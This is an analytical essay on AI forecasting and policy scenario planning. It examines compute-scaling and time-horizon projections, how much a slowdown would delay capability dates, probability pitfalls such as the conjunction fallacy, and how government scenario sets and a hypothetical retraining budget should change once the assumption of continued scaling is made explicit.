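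The first requirement is money, since the cluster for one leading model would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US gross domestic product. Epoch AI thinks investors could justify this if AI developers' revenue kept tripling every year and passed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Spending plans in 2025 were consistent with the trend until 2028, so the last two years of growth depended on decisions investors had not yet made.

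The largest training runs of 2025 used more than 100 megawatts, and those of 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts. Only the largest power plants produce that much, so developers would probably have to spread a run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI concedes that runs beyond a few gigawatts may be impractical by 2030.

Data is the hardest requirement to estimate. People have written somewhere between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public text. Images, video and audio might increase the stock tenfold, if models can learn as much from them. Synthetic data could add more. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems to generate trillions of tokens for training its R1 model. An earlier forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, estimated that the data available by 2030, excluding synthetic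 data, would allow training runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² operations. The low end is smaller than the run that *AI in 2030* projects, and the high end is 2,000 times larger.

Epoch AI says less about what would happen if the trend broke. It suggests that if AI stopped improving, companies might cut back on training and make money by selling AI about as capable as what already exists. It calls continued growth the most likely outcome but gives no probability.

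Because the numbers are explicit, readers can check them against one another. Epoch AI projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 10²⁹ FLOP, or 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. That implies 10²⁶ FLOP for the 2025 models, but Grok 4, which came out that year, used about five times as much. A scenario writer who multiplies Grok 4's compute by 1,000 will therefore get a training run five times larger than one who copies the 10²⁹ figure, a difference of about a year's growth, so a growth rate is not much use unless the scenario also gives the compute it starts from.

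The top of the range also clashes with another figure. Epoch AI puts growth in the world's stock of AI chips at 2.3-fold a year and says that a single leading run occupies about 2.5% of the stock. After five years of fourfold growth in training compute, a run would occupy

$$2.5\% \times \left(\frac{4}{2.3}\right)^5 \approx 40\%$$

of all the AI chips in the world. With fivefold growth the answer is 121%, which is impossible unless runs take longer or chip production speeds up. Nobody could find a problem like this in a scenario that mentions only "continued progress".

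### Rewriting a vague sentence

Suppose that a scenario contains the sentence "As AI continues its rapid advance, agents will take on year-long projects by the end of the decade." Readers can't tell what has to continue, how fast, or what sort of project the author means. A more careful version might be:

> If developers keep quadrupling their compute every year, and nobody stops them for long, AI agents in mid-2030 will succeed at about half of the software projects that take a skilled person a year. If growth in compute halves from January 2028, they will reach that level in late 2032.

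This is short enough for the main text. An annex can then set out the five claims, all of which have to hold until mid-2030:

| Claim | Rate | Evidence | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs keep growing | Compute for training and research grows fourfold a year | Epoch AI's trend since 2010; spending plans to 2028 | Late 2032, if growth halves from January 2028 |
| Inputs keep buying capability | The 50% time horizon doubles every seven months, from 12 hours in February 2026 | METR's series since 2019, which is unreliable above 16 hours | No date; agents stay near the level they have reached |
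| The same methods carry progress | No new kind of system is necessary | The record since 2019, including the change to reasoning models | No date; progress waits for an invention |
| Efficiency gains go on | 2.8-fold a year | Ho and colleagues' estimate, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold | About six months later, if gains fall to 1.8-fold from January 2028 |
| Nobody halts it | No pause lasts more than three months | OpenAI's two pauses in 2026, 25 days in total | Later by up to the length of the pause |

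The careful version is a much weaker claim than the vague one seemed to be, because it covers only software and half of the projects fail. An author who wants to claim more has to find evidence for it.

### What happens to time horizons if compute slows

The late-2032 date requires a rule for converting slower compute growth into slower growth in time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive one from a small economic model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

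The model has two main assumptions. The time horizon depends on effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency). And algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute, with good ideas possibly getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. From the first assumption,

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \varepsilon\,(g_{\text{training}} + g_{\text{algorithms}})$$

where each $g$ is a growth rate and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. From the second assumption, progress in algorithms settles at a fixed multiple, $r$, of the growth in compute for experiments. If a developer always splits its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at one rate, $g$, and the equation becomes

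$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \varepsilon\,(1 + r)\,g$$

Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so $\varepsilon$ must have been roughly constant too. If $\varepsilon$ stays constant, the two growth rates will stay proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

Halving here means halving the number of doublings a year, so fourfold annual growth (two doublings) becomes twofold growth (one doubling).

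The estimates are fairly consistent. Whitfill and colleagues put $\varepsilon$ at about 0.45 and take an $r$ of about 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. With those values, fourfold growth in compute doubles the time horizon every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR found for 2019 to 2025.

To test whether $\varepsilon$ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly the same and mainly the compute differs. Time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales was close to a straight line, and one shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups. Adjusting for how efficiently each developer had divided its compute between model size and data raised that to 95%. They do not consider the test decisive. Most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened slightly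 at the top.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. Under that projection, compute keeps growing at about the old rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon starts out shorter and more of its growth has to happen after compute slows. If the flattening in the test is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late instead of the two years in the main model.

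Recent data fit the model less well. METR estimates a doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023, about 1.6 times as fast as every seven months. If growth in compute were the only cause, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to nearly tenfold a year, and Epoch AI's figures show no sign of that. Reasoning training probably explains part of the difference. If it produced a one-time gain, the old relationship could return from a higher starting level, but a forecaster can't simply assume that it will.

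### The feedback loop that the model leaves out

Whitfill and colleagues treat experiments as the only source of better algorithms. This rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms make the systems better researchers, and progress speeds up without extra chips. They say openly that they exclude this loop, and that their model is accurate only until one begins.

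An appendix adds human researchers to the model. Halving the growth in compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year. AI researchers could multiply much faster. By the appendix's formula, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to offset a halving of compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year. That is fast but not absurd, since the world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in one year. AI agents would also have to be as useful as human researchers, which METR's tests on open-ended work give some reason to doubt.

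Studies of the question disagree. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, concludes that there is a good chance a shortage of compute would not prevent the loop. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* argues the opposite, mainly because researchers would run short of real-world data and of compute for experiments. METR's tentative finding that AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's recent speed-up supports Forethought's view, though Tadepalli's reply puts AI's share below half.

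An author who uses the proportional rule should therefore write "no software-only loop before the end date" beside it. In a scenario like *AI 2027*, the rule can't be used after AI takes over the research.

### Why compute may slow

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho (2025), gives a reason to expect slower growth even if AI keeps improving. A lead time is the period between planning a project to build a model and deploying the model. It gets longer as projects get bigger:

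| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

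Edelman and Ho think investors will fund expansion in steps of about tenfold, although in theory they could pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. Because the costs are enormous and the returns uncertain, Edelman and Ho expect investors to wait to see what each step earns before paying for the next. Longer lead times make that wait longer.

One rough estimate is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

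The article's argument for a delay is more convincing than its five-year figure, which is difficult to reproduce. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a year for each gives a delay of less than two years. The rest must come from delays that accumulate over successive rounds of investment, but the article has no worked calculation. Near the end, Edelman and Ho also say lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, although their main estimate is a year.

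They also give reasons why the slowdown might be milder. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects usually take one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers used a larger share of their chips for training.

So far the slowdown has hardly appeared. Chip sales are still growing about 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the total computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that the supplier Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, because the number of chips rose by about 65% and the newer ones were more powerful. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now forecasts January 2028. This is only weak evidence against them, because the longest lead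 times are for new chip factories, which the industry would need later.

If the projection for 2035 is right, OpenAI's spending on compute would grow at roughly half the speed of the trend, taking about ten years to grow as much as the trend projects in five. Computing power would slow less because chips keep getting cheaper. If a dollar continues to buy 49% more performance each year, compute would still grow at about 70% of its former rate.

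### How much a slowdown changes the date

The following example is arithmetic and not a forecast. It starts from METR's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026 and aims at 2,000 hours, about one working year. The number of doublings is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{2{,}000}{12}\right) \approx 7.4$$

At seven months each, the 7.4 doublings take almost 52 months and end in mid-2030. If the growth rate halves in January 2028, about 3.3 doublings will be complete by then, after 23 months. The remaining 4.1 will take 14 months each, or 57 months in total, which moves the date to late 2032.

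If horizons double every four months, as more recent data suggest, nearly six of the doublings are complete by January 2028. Horizons reach 2,000 hours in mid-2028 without the slowdown and in early 2029 with it.

There is a shortcut. If $T$ is the date at which AI would have reached the target, $s$ is the date of the slowdown, and $f$ is the fraction of the old growth rate that remains, then

$$\text{delay} = \left(\frac{1}{f} - 1\right)(T - s)$$

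When growth halves, $f$ is 0.5 and the delay equals the time that was left when the slowdown began. The time left was 29 months at the slower rate and six or seven months at the faster one. If AI reaches the target before the slowdown, there is no delay.

The table applies the same slowdown to a nearer target and a more distant one, the ten years of work that Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

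| Target | Doubling every 7 months | With the slowdown | Doubling every 4 months | With the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (170 hours) | Spring 2028 | Late summer 2028 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2027 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | Late 2032 | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | Spring 2032 | Late summer 2036 | Late summer 2029 | Spring 2031 |

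The premise that scaling continues matters most when a scenario's target lies well beyond the date when compute growth slows. A scenario about AI doing month-long projects in 2029 loses little by leaving out what happens to compute after 2027, but one about AI doing a decade of work in 2032 implies a claim about compute even if it never mentions it.

In a milder slowdown, compute growth drops from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales. Then $f$ is 0.66, and the date for a year of work moves from mid-2030 to late summer 2031.

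The doubling time matters about as much as the slowdown. Even if nothing slows, a doubling time of seven months instead of four puts the date for the one-year target almost two years later. The starting point matters less. If the true horizon in February 2026 was 5 or 28 hours, as the robustness check of METR's data allows, the mid-2030 date moves by about nine months in either direction. Nobody has measured how AI performs on tasks that take a year, so all these dates depend on extrapolating far beyond the data.

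### How likely the five claims are together

Dates are only half of a stated premise, since readers also want to know how likely it is to hold. Suppose that an author gives each of the five claims an 80% chance of holding until 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

A scenario can therefore depend on five likely things and still be unlikely. But the five are not independent, since the failure of one can cause others to fail. If all five always held or failed together, the chance that they all hold would be 80%.

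A common cause gives something in between. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI earns a lot of money, in which case each claim has a 95% chance of holding, and a 30% chance that it earns little, in which case each has a 45% chance. Each claim still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now

$$0.7 \times 0.95^5 + 0.3 \times 0.45^5 \approx 0.55$$

The claim that nobody halts scaling may instead become less likely to hold when AI does well, because very capable AI gives governments more reason to step in. If it has a 75% chance of holding when AI does well and a 92% chance when it doesn't, the probability that all the claims hold falls to 44%. An author who can't settle on one of these figures can at least publish the range and explain which claims are likely to fail together.

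### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

People tend to judge a story more likely when details are added to it. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the suspension would follow. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires both the suspension and an invasion. But the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

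People also judged a 30% fall in American oil consumption more likely when the question mentioned a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suggested in their 1983 paper that people find it natural to judge how likely the effect is once the cause has happened, and that this higher number raises their estimate of both events happening.

AI scenarios are full of causes that make an outcome seem more believable. "AI agents do most office work in 2030" may seem less likely than "a breakthrough in 2027 brings in a flood of investment, and by 2030 AI agents do most office work", even though the second version requires everything in the first and more. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that judging probability from scenarios favours a plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps over a failure that could come about in many unlikely ways. Continued scaling is such a plan, and it could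 fail because of a war, a recession, a court case or a dozen other things, none of which looks likely enough to deserve its own scenario.

Writing the premise down doesn't fully stop a scenario's details from making it seem more likely than it is, because a table of rates and reasons adds persuasive detail too. Readers can guard against this by estimating the probability of the outcome alone before reading the scenario, then assigning no higher a probability to the outcome and the scenario together.

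### Multiplying too many steps

A sceptic can also make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. The essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies estimated probabilities of 16% to 95% for a series of necessary steps and arrives at 0.4%.

In the comments below the essay, a critic called the argument unnecessarily conjunctive, meaning that it required too many things to happen together. He compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by requiring each of the five to be above its own average. The chance is one half, but this method gives one in 32 because it leaves out the cases in which a high value makes up for a low one.

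One of the essay's writers replied that they had not treated the steps as independent. Each probability was conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. This is the right method, and it answers part of the objection, but conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. Someone who doubts that developers can keep buying chips has to imagine a world in which they did and work out what else would be true. In that world, investors were probably pleased with the results, so the next step should get a higher probability than it would on its own.

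The reply also leaves out alternative routes. The five claims describe one way to reach a capable AI in 2030, and a strong trend can offset a weak one. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year where the author assumed fourfold, efficiency gains of 4.5-fold a year would make up for it, which is still inside Ho and colleagues' interval. So 33%, or 55%, is the chance that scaling continues exactly as described. The chance of the capability itself is higher, and an author should state which of the two the number refers to.

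Counting routes can also lead to overestimates. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who adds up the chances of many routes, each slightly too high, can make an event look almost certain. Suppose an optimist lists five ways to reach year-long projects by 2030 and gives each a 30% chance. Adding them gives 150%, which is impossible. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 83%, but all five probably need chips from the same few factories, so a single shortage could block them all.

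## Revising the scenarios and the policy advice once the premise is stated

Once an author has stated the premise that scaling continues, some but not all of the scenario set's advice will need to change. The author can identify which advice to change by sorting the conclusions by the claims they depend on. The author then has to decide how to repair the set, which warning signs to watch, and when to check them.

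### Sorting the conclusions

Four conclusions recur in the audited sets. The table shows what would happen to each conclusion for 2030 if one of the five claims failed at the start of 2027 and the others held as far as they could.

| Conclusion | Inputs stop growing | Inputs stop buying capability | Current methods run out | Efficiency gains end | A long halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI displaces office workers on a large scale | Weaker: it happens later | Falls | Falls, until somebody invents a new method | Weaker: AI labour stays expensive | Falls |
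| A few firms dominate the frontier | Weaker: rivals catch up through efficiency | Falls | Falls | Stronger | Holds if the halt binds everyone |
| Systems already in use cause serious harm | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Open models close the gap with the leaders | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Weaker | Depends on whom the halt binds |

The first row covers job displacement on the scale of GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario. In that scenario, AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks from 2029, unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. Displacement on that scale doesn't follow if models stop improving in 2027. We can still draw the smaller conclusion that firms will hire fewer junior staff for routine work as they adopt the AI they can already buy.

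The Centre for Future Generations would probably object to the word "falls", because it argues that current systems are enough to change labour markets fundamentally. That may be true, but changing what people do at work is a much smaller effect than leaving half of the displaced without a job. The author should state the two conclusions in separate sentences and attach the condition only to the one about job losses.

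The conclusions about dominant firms and open models are nearly opposite depending on which source of progress stops. If extra spending stops producing better models, rivals catch up. If efficiency gains end instead, the leaders are safer than before, because matching last year's model gets cheaper only as chips improve.

The scenarios mostly follow this pattern. In GO-Science's set, open-weight models close most of the gap in Open Frontier, where progress slows, but trail by about 18 months in Transformation Economy, where progress does not slow. In the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, Europe builds on open-source gains while American investment stalls, and by 2027 smaller and cheaper models run locally.

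Both conclusions can be true if the leaders keep their lead while open models become good enough for most purposes, which is roughly what GO-Science expects. A ministry deciding whether to build its services on open models still needs to know that predicting a narrowing gap largely means predicting that scaling will slow down.

Harms from existing systems don't depend on any of the claims. A criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model keeps it through a chip shortage, a plateau or a ban on training. Policymakers can therefore act now on advice that rests on these harms. Worse harms do depend on the premise. For example, the weeks-long automated cyberattacks in Open Frontier would require better AI than that of 2026.

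### Four ways to repair a set

The easiest remedy is to keep the scenarios and state the condition they depend on. CFG does this in one clause, writing that agents could soon handle software tasks of days or weeks "if this exponential trend continues". Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory quotes Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote a review of long-term American energy forecasts, as saying that every forecast has hidden assumptions and that the best forecasters make them explicit. *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy* similarly says that statisticians tend to forget or not mention that they have assumed a stable pattern, and so raise expectations that they can't meet.

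Stating that the scenarios assume continued AI scaling takes only a sentence, but it gives planners nothing to test a policy against, and people who summarise the scenarios may leave it out. The sentence is enough if all the advice would still hold without continued scaling, or if the decision is due so soon that a break in the trend would hardly matter.

Moving the slowdown earlier takes more than changing the date, because a scenario with only the date changed will contradict itself. If GO-Science changed "after 2028" to "in 2027" in Slow Burn, the market correction of 2028 would probably have to come sooner as well. The AI of 2030 would also be less capable, which would affect the passages on jobs, security and military power.

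An author can lower the capability floor by letting AI in at least one scenario stay roughly as it is when the text is finished. Such a scenario can still be interesting. In the OECD's Progress Stalls, as The Northlines summarises it, people go on spreading existing AI and building new applications for it. One drawback is that a low floor goes out of date quickly, as the OECD's did before the paper appeared. GO-Science would also have to redefine its capability scale, because even the lowest score stands for AI well beyond that of 2026. Departments that already use the scores would then have to redo their comparisons.

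Adding a scenario takes the most work. Somebody has to write it and check that it is consistent, and every team that uses the set has one more future to work through. The work is worthwhile when two causes of a stall call for opposite decisions, as a chip shortage and a ceiling on current methods do for a company that wants to replace clerks with agents. A short variant may be enough. Hobbs and colleagues attach potential variations to each of their four scenarios, and a variant on the cause of a stall would take half a page.

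For GO-Science's set, the best option is probably to rewrite one of the two slow scenarios, which moves the slowdown and lowers the floor together. The core of it might be:

> Early in 2027, developers find that larger models and more reasoning training no longer help with unfamiliar tasks. Investment falls, but firms keep adopting existing AI. By 2030, most offices use agents that are about as capable as the best of 2026 but much cheaper and supported by better software.

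This scenario, which one could call Standstill, breaks the claim that inputs keep buying capability and leaves efficiency gains intact.

### Signs that a claim is failing

A condition is more useful if people can tell when it stops being true. For each claim, the author can name something to measure, a threshold and a source for the data. The thresholds below are untested suggestions.

| Claim | Sign of failure | Threshold | Where to look |
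|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs keep growing | Sales of AI chips, measured in computing power, slow down | Less than 1.5-fold growth on the year before, two quarters running | Epoch AI's chip data; developers' spending plans |
| Inputs keep buying capability | New models score little better although compute keeps growing | The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by less than 6 points in a year | Epoch AI; trials on real work |
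| The same methods carry progress | Larger models and more reasoning training both stop helping on new tasks | Two leading developers say so, or a different kind of system takes the lead | Technical reports; METR's open-ended evaluations |
| Efficiency gains go on | Matching a fixed score takes nearly as much compute as it did a year ago | Less than a 1.8-fold gain in a year | New estimates of algorithmic progress |
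| Nobody halts it | A developer, court or government stops training | A pause of more than 90 days, or one that binds two leading developers | Company announcements; legislation |

The chip threshold comes from a simple calculation. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the world's stock grew only 1.5-fold a year while theirs kept quadrupling, they would have 53% of it after one year and would need 142% of it after two. The 6 points in the second row are the yearly gain of models without reasoning training, while the leading models gained 14. The efficiency threshold is the lower end of Ho and colleagues' interval.

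The sign for methods is the weakest of the five, because a developer whose methods had stopped working would have strong reasons not to disclose it. Outsiders could also easily mistake the failure for a failure of the second claim.

Flat scores are also ambiguous, because a test can run out of hard questions. METR's time horizons became unreliable above 16 hours for this reason, and a planner who saw them level off there could easily have concluded that AI had stopped improving. Before treating a flat score as a warning, someone should check that the test still contains tasks the best models fail.

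With five signs to watch, false alarms will be common. If each has a 10% chance of crossing its threshold by accident in a given year, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

So crossing a threshold should lead to a review of the scenarios before any change of policy. Planners should also watch for AI advancing faster than the slowest scenario, as it did with GO-Science's AI Disappoints. A matching upper threshold, such as time horizons doubling twice as fast as the scenario assumes, would detect this.

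### Review dates and assumption drag

In *Forecasting*, Ascher (1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, economics, energy, transport and technology. He blamed much of their error on outdated core assumptions, and used the term "assumption drag" for keeping an assumption after the data have contradicted it.

Danish road forecasts are a good example. After the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, petrol prices rose, real wages fell, and road traffic declined for the first time in decades. Planners expected the decline to last and adjusted their models accordingly, but the effects wore off during the 1980s and traffic boomed. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2013) found that the error in Danish road forecasts grew from 3% to 55% in about a decade. They consider assumption drag the best explanation, though they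 do not test it against others.

The Danish planners mistook a temporary dip for a lasting change, built it into their models, and kept it there too long. The usual advice that forecasters should update sooner doesn't address the first of these mistakes. Anyone who rewrites an AI scenario set after two disappointing model releases could make the same one, which is a reason to check the evidence again some months later before changing a scenario.

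Better modelling is unlikely to make reviews unnecessary. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 road and rail projects in 14 countries and found that accuracy had not improved over 30 years. They infer that more realistic assumptions would probably help more than better models. This evidence is indirect, and the rail forecasts were so consistently too high that much of their error may have come from promoters wanting their projects approved.

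How soon a set of AI scenarios needs its first review depends on when real systems will reach its floor. For the invented labour ministry's set, whose floor was week-long projects, that was between five months and a year away. GO-Science revised its first set about two and a half years after the workshops. Over that period, time horizons grow about 20-fold if they double every seven months and about 180-fold if they double every four.

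A reasonable schedule would be to check the five signs every six months and review the whole set every year. The review date belongs on the first page, beside the condition, with the name of the person responsible.

Reviewing the scenarios achieves little if nobody can change the policy. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass, and the Centre for Future Generations expects it to be hard to amend. A policy based on a conditional scenario therefore needs its own decision points, ideally soon after each review.

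### A retraining plan with and without the premise

As a hypothetical example, a British department plans to pay for retraining 100,000 office workers by the end of 2030. GO-Science's 2026 scenarios are suitable for testing this plan because they leave out UK government policy. The World Economic Forum's four futures for jobs would be a poor choice because one of their two axes is how ready workers are for AI. In Supercharged Progress, for example, people across the economy already have the skills to use AI well, so a retraining plan would look good because the scenario already includes its intended result.

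The published scenarios give the department plenty of detail about jobs. In Slow Burn, job losses hit mainly junior staff in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy, and people who change careers often take large pay cuts. In Open Frontier, many workers in finance, technology and professional services are laid off, including some middle managers, but most find other work. In Augmented Growth, unemployment stays stable and there are many new jobs integrating AI into firms and overseeing it. In Transformation Economy, there are also new jobs, but they require manual skill, physical presence or human contact.

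AI displaces at least some workers in all five scenarios, so the plan looks sound in all of them. The scenarios differ in how many people need it and what those people should learn. The table adds a column for Standstill.

| Part of the plan | The five published scenarios | Standstill |
|---|---|---|
| Number of places | From few in Slow Burn to very many in Transformation Economy and Take-Off | Few |
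| Who goes first | Mostly people in junior or routine jobs | The same people |
| Courses in directing AI agents and checking their work | Useful in the slower scenarios, much less so in Transformation Economy, where people rarely overrule AI | Useful, and the material stays current |
| Courses for care work and skilled trades | Most valuable in Transformation Economy | Useful to the few who want to change career |
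| Support for people who take a pay cut | Needed in at least three scenarios | Probably needed, for fewer people |

Stating the premise greatly changes the number of places the department should offer, and therefore most of the budget, but it hardly changes whom the department should help first or whether it should offer courses in working with AI.

Some made-up figures show how. Suppose a place costs £5,000 and is worth £15,000 to the country if somebody needs it, and nothing otherwise. If AI keeps improving, 100,000 people will need a place, and if it stops in early 2027, only 20,000 will. The department can pay for all 100,000 places in 2027, or it can pay for 20,000 that year, check the signs in mid-2028, and add the other 80,000 if they are needed, at £6,000 each because of the rush.

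| Plan | Net benefit if AI keeps improving | Net benefit if it stops in early 2027 | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 places in 2027 | £1,000 million | –£200 million | £400 million |
| 20,000 in 2027, up to 80,000 more in 2028 | £920 million | £200 million | £560 million |
| 20,000 places only | £200 million | £200 million | £200 million |

A department that takes scaling for granted looks only at the first column of figures and buys everything at once. If $p$ is the chance that AI keeps improving, the plan in two stages costs £80 million in one case and saves £400 million in the other, so the two plans are equally good when

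$$80p = 400(1 - p)$$

which gives a $p$ of 83%. Below that, it is better to wait before buying the rest. Doing nothing beyond the first 20,000 places is a poor choice unless $p$ is very low, so doubt about scaling is a reason to stage the plan and hardly a reason to cancel it.

This result depends on being able to add the later places in time. Transformation Economy has large job losses from 2029, so a decision in mid-2028 leaves little time to add them. If a quarter of the later places came too late to help anyone, the two-stage plan would bring only £620 million in the fast case, and buying everything at once would be better whenever $p$ was above 51%.

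Transport planners have made both kinds of mistake. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that forecasters for Bangkok's Skytrain expected 2.5 times as many passengers as came, which left the operator with idle trains and platforms that were too long. In Britain, forecasters underestimated traffic, so some roads were built too small, and widening a busy road costs far more than building it wide at the start.

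The plan's funding is also at risk in Transformation Economy, because income tax receipts fall while welfare spending rises. The department would need the most places when the Treasury could least afford them. Setting aside a reserve in 2027 would help, and the case for doing so rests on the scenarios in which AI advances most.

### The case against revising

Scenarios with weak AI may make officials complacent. The Centre for Future Generations thinks that many policymakers already underestimate how much change AI will bring, and that most policy frameworks assume there is time to adapt gradually. A minister who dislikes the fast scenarios could point to Standstill and do nothing. GO-Science warns in its outlook to 2040 that slow progress makes sudden breakthroughs more likely to catch institutions off guard later.

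This is a real danger, but it is mostly a reason to write the slow scenario well. Even Standstill includes cyberattacks, job losses among junior staff and services that depend on AI. It could also have an ending in which somebody invents a better method in 2031 and progress resumes within months, much as in one ending of CFG's Plateau. A department testing a plan against that ending would have to ask how it had used the extra years.

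Another objection is that nobody wants more scenarios. A department with 12 policies has 60 combinations to discuss with five scenarios and 72 with six. Rewriting an existing scenario avoids this. In the 2026 set, GO-Science describes what AI can do in almost the same words in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and again in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. The five scenarios therefore contain only three levels of capability, and moving either Slow Burn or Open Frontier to an earlier date would add variety without adding a scenario.

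The best argument for leaving the premise fixed is that people who expected AI to stop improving in 2023, 2024 or 2025 were wrong each time. A planner who gives every doubt its own scenario will also waste a lot of effort. Fixing the premise is sensible for decisions that fall due in 2027, but less so for later ones, because scaling by then depends on spending that investors have yet to approve. An author can fix the premise up to a stated date and vary it afterwards. In the retraining example, treating scaling as certain was the right choice only if the probability that it would continue was above 83%, or above 51% if late places were partly useless. A good track record could justify a probability that high, but the author should have to state it.

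GO-Science also says that scenarios should be "stretching" and are not meant to be exhaustive, which would justify leaving out a dull future. But which scenarios stretch people depends on what they already believe. In 2023, many officials needed prompting to imagine AI doing most office work. The health department that adapted the 2026 set had already made high capability its baseline, so Standstill would have challenged its assumptions more than Take-Off did.

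All of this depends on planners acting differently when they can see an assumption, which is uncertain. Koomey's advice assumes that fully informed users make better choices. RAND's small pilot study of structured techniques examined only what analysts wrote, so it doesn't show whether their readers acted differently. A government could test the idea fairly cheaply by giving half of its policy teams a summary that states the assumption on the first page and the other half a summary that omits it. It could then ask both for a plan and count how many plans in each group include a decision point before 2030.
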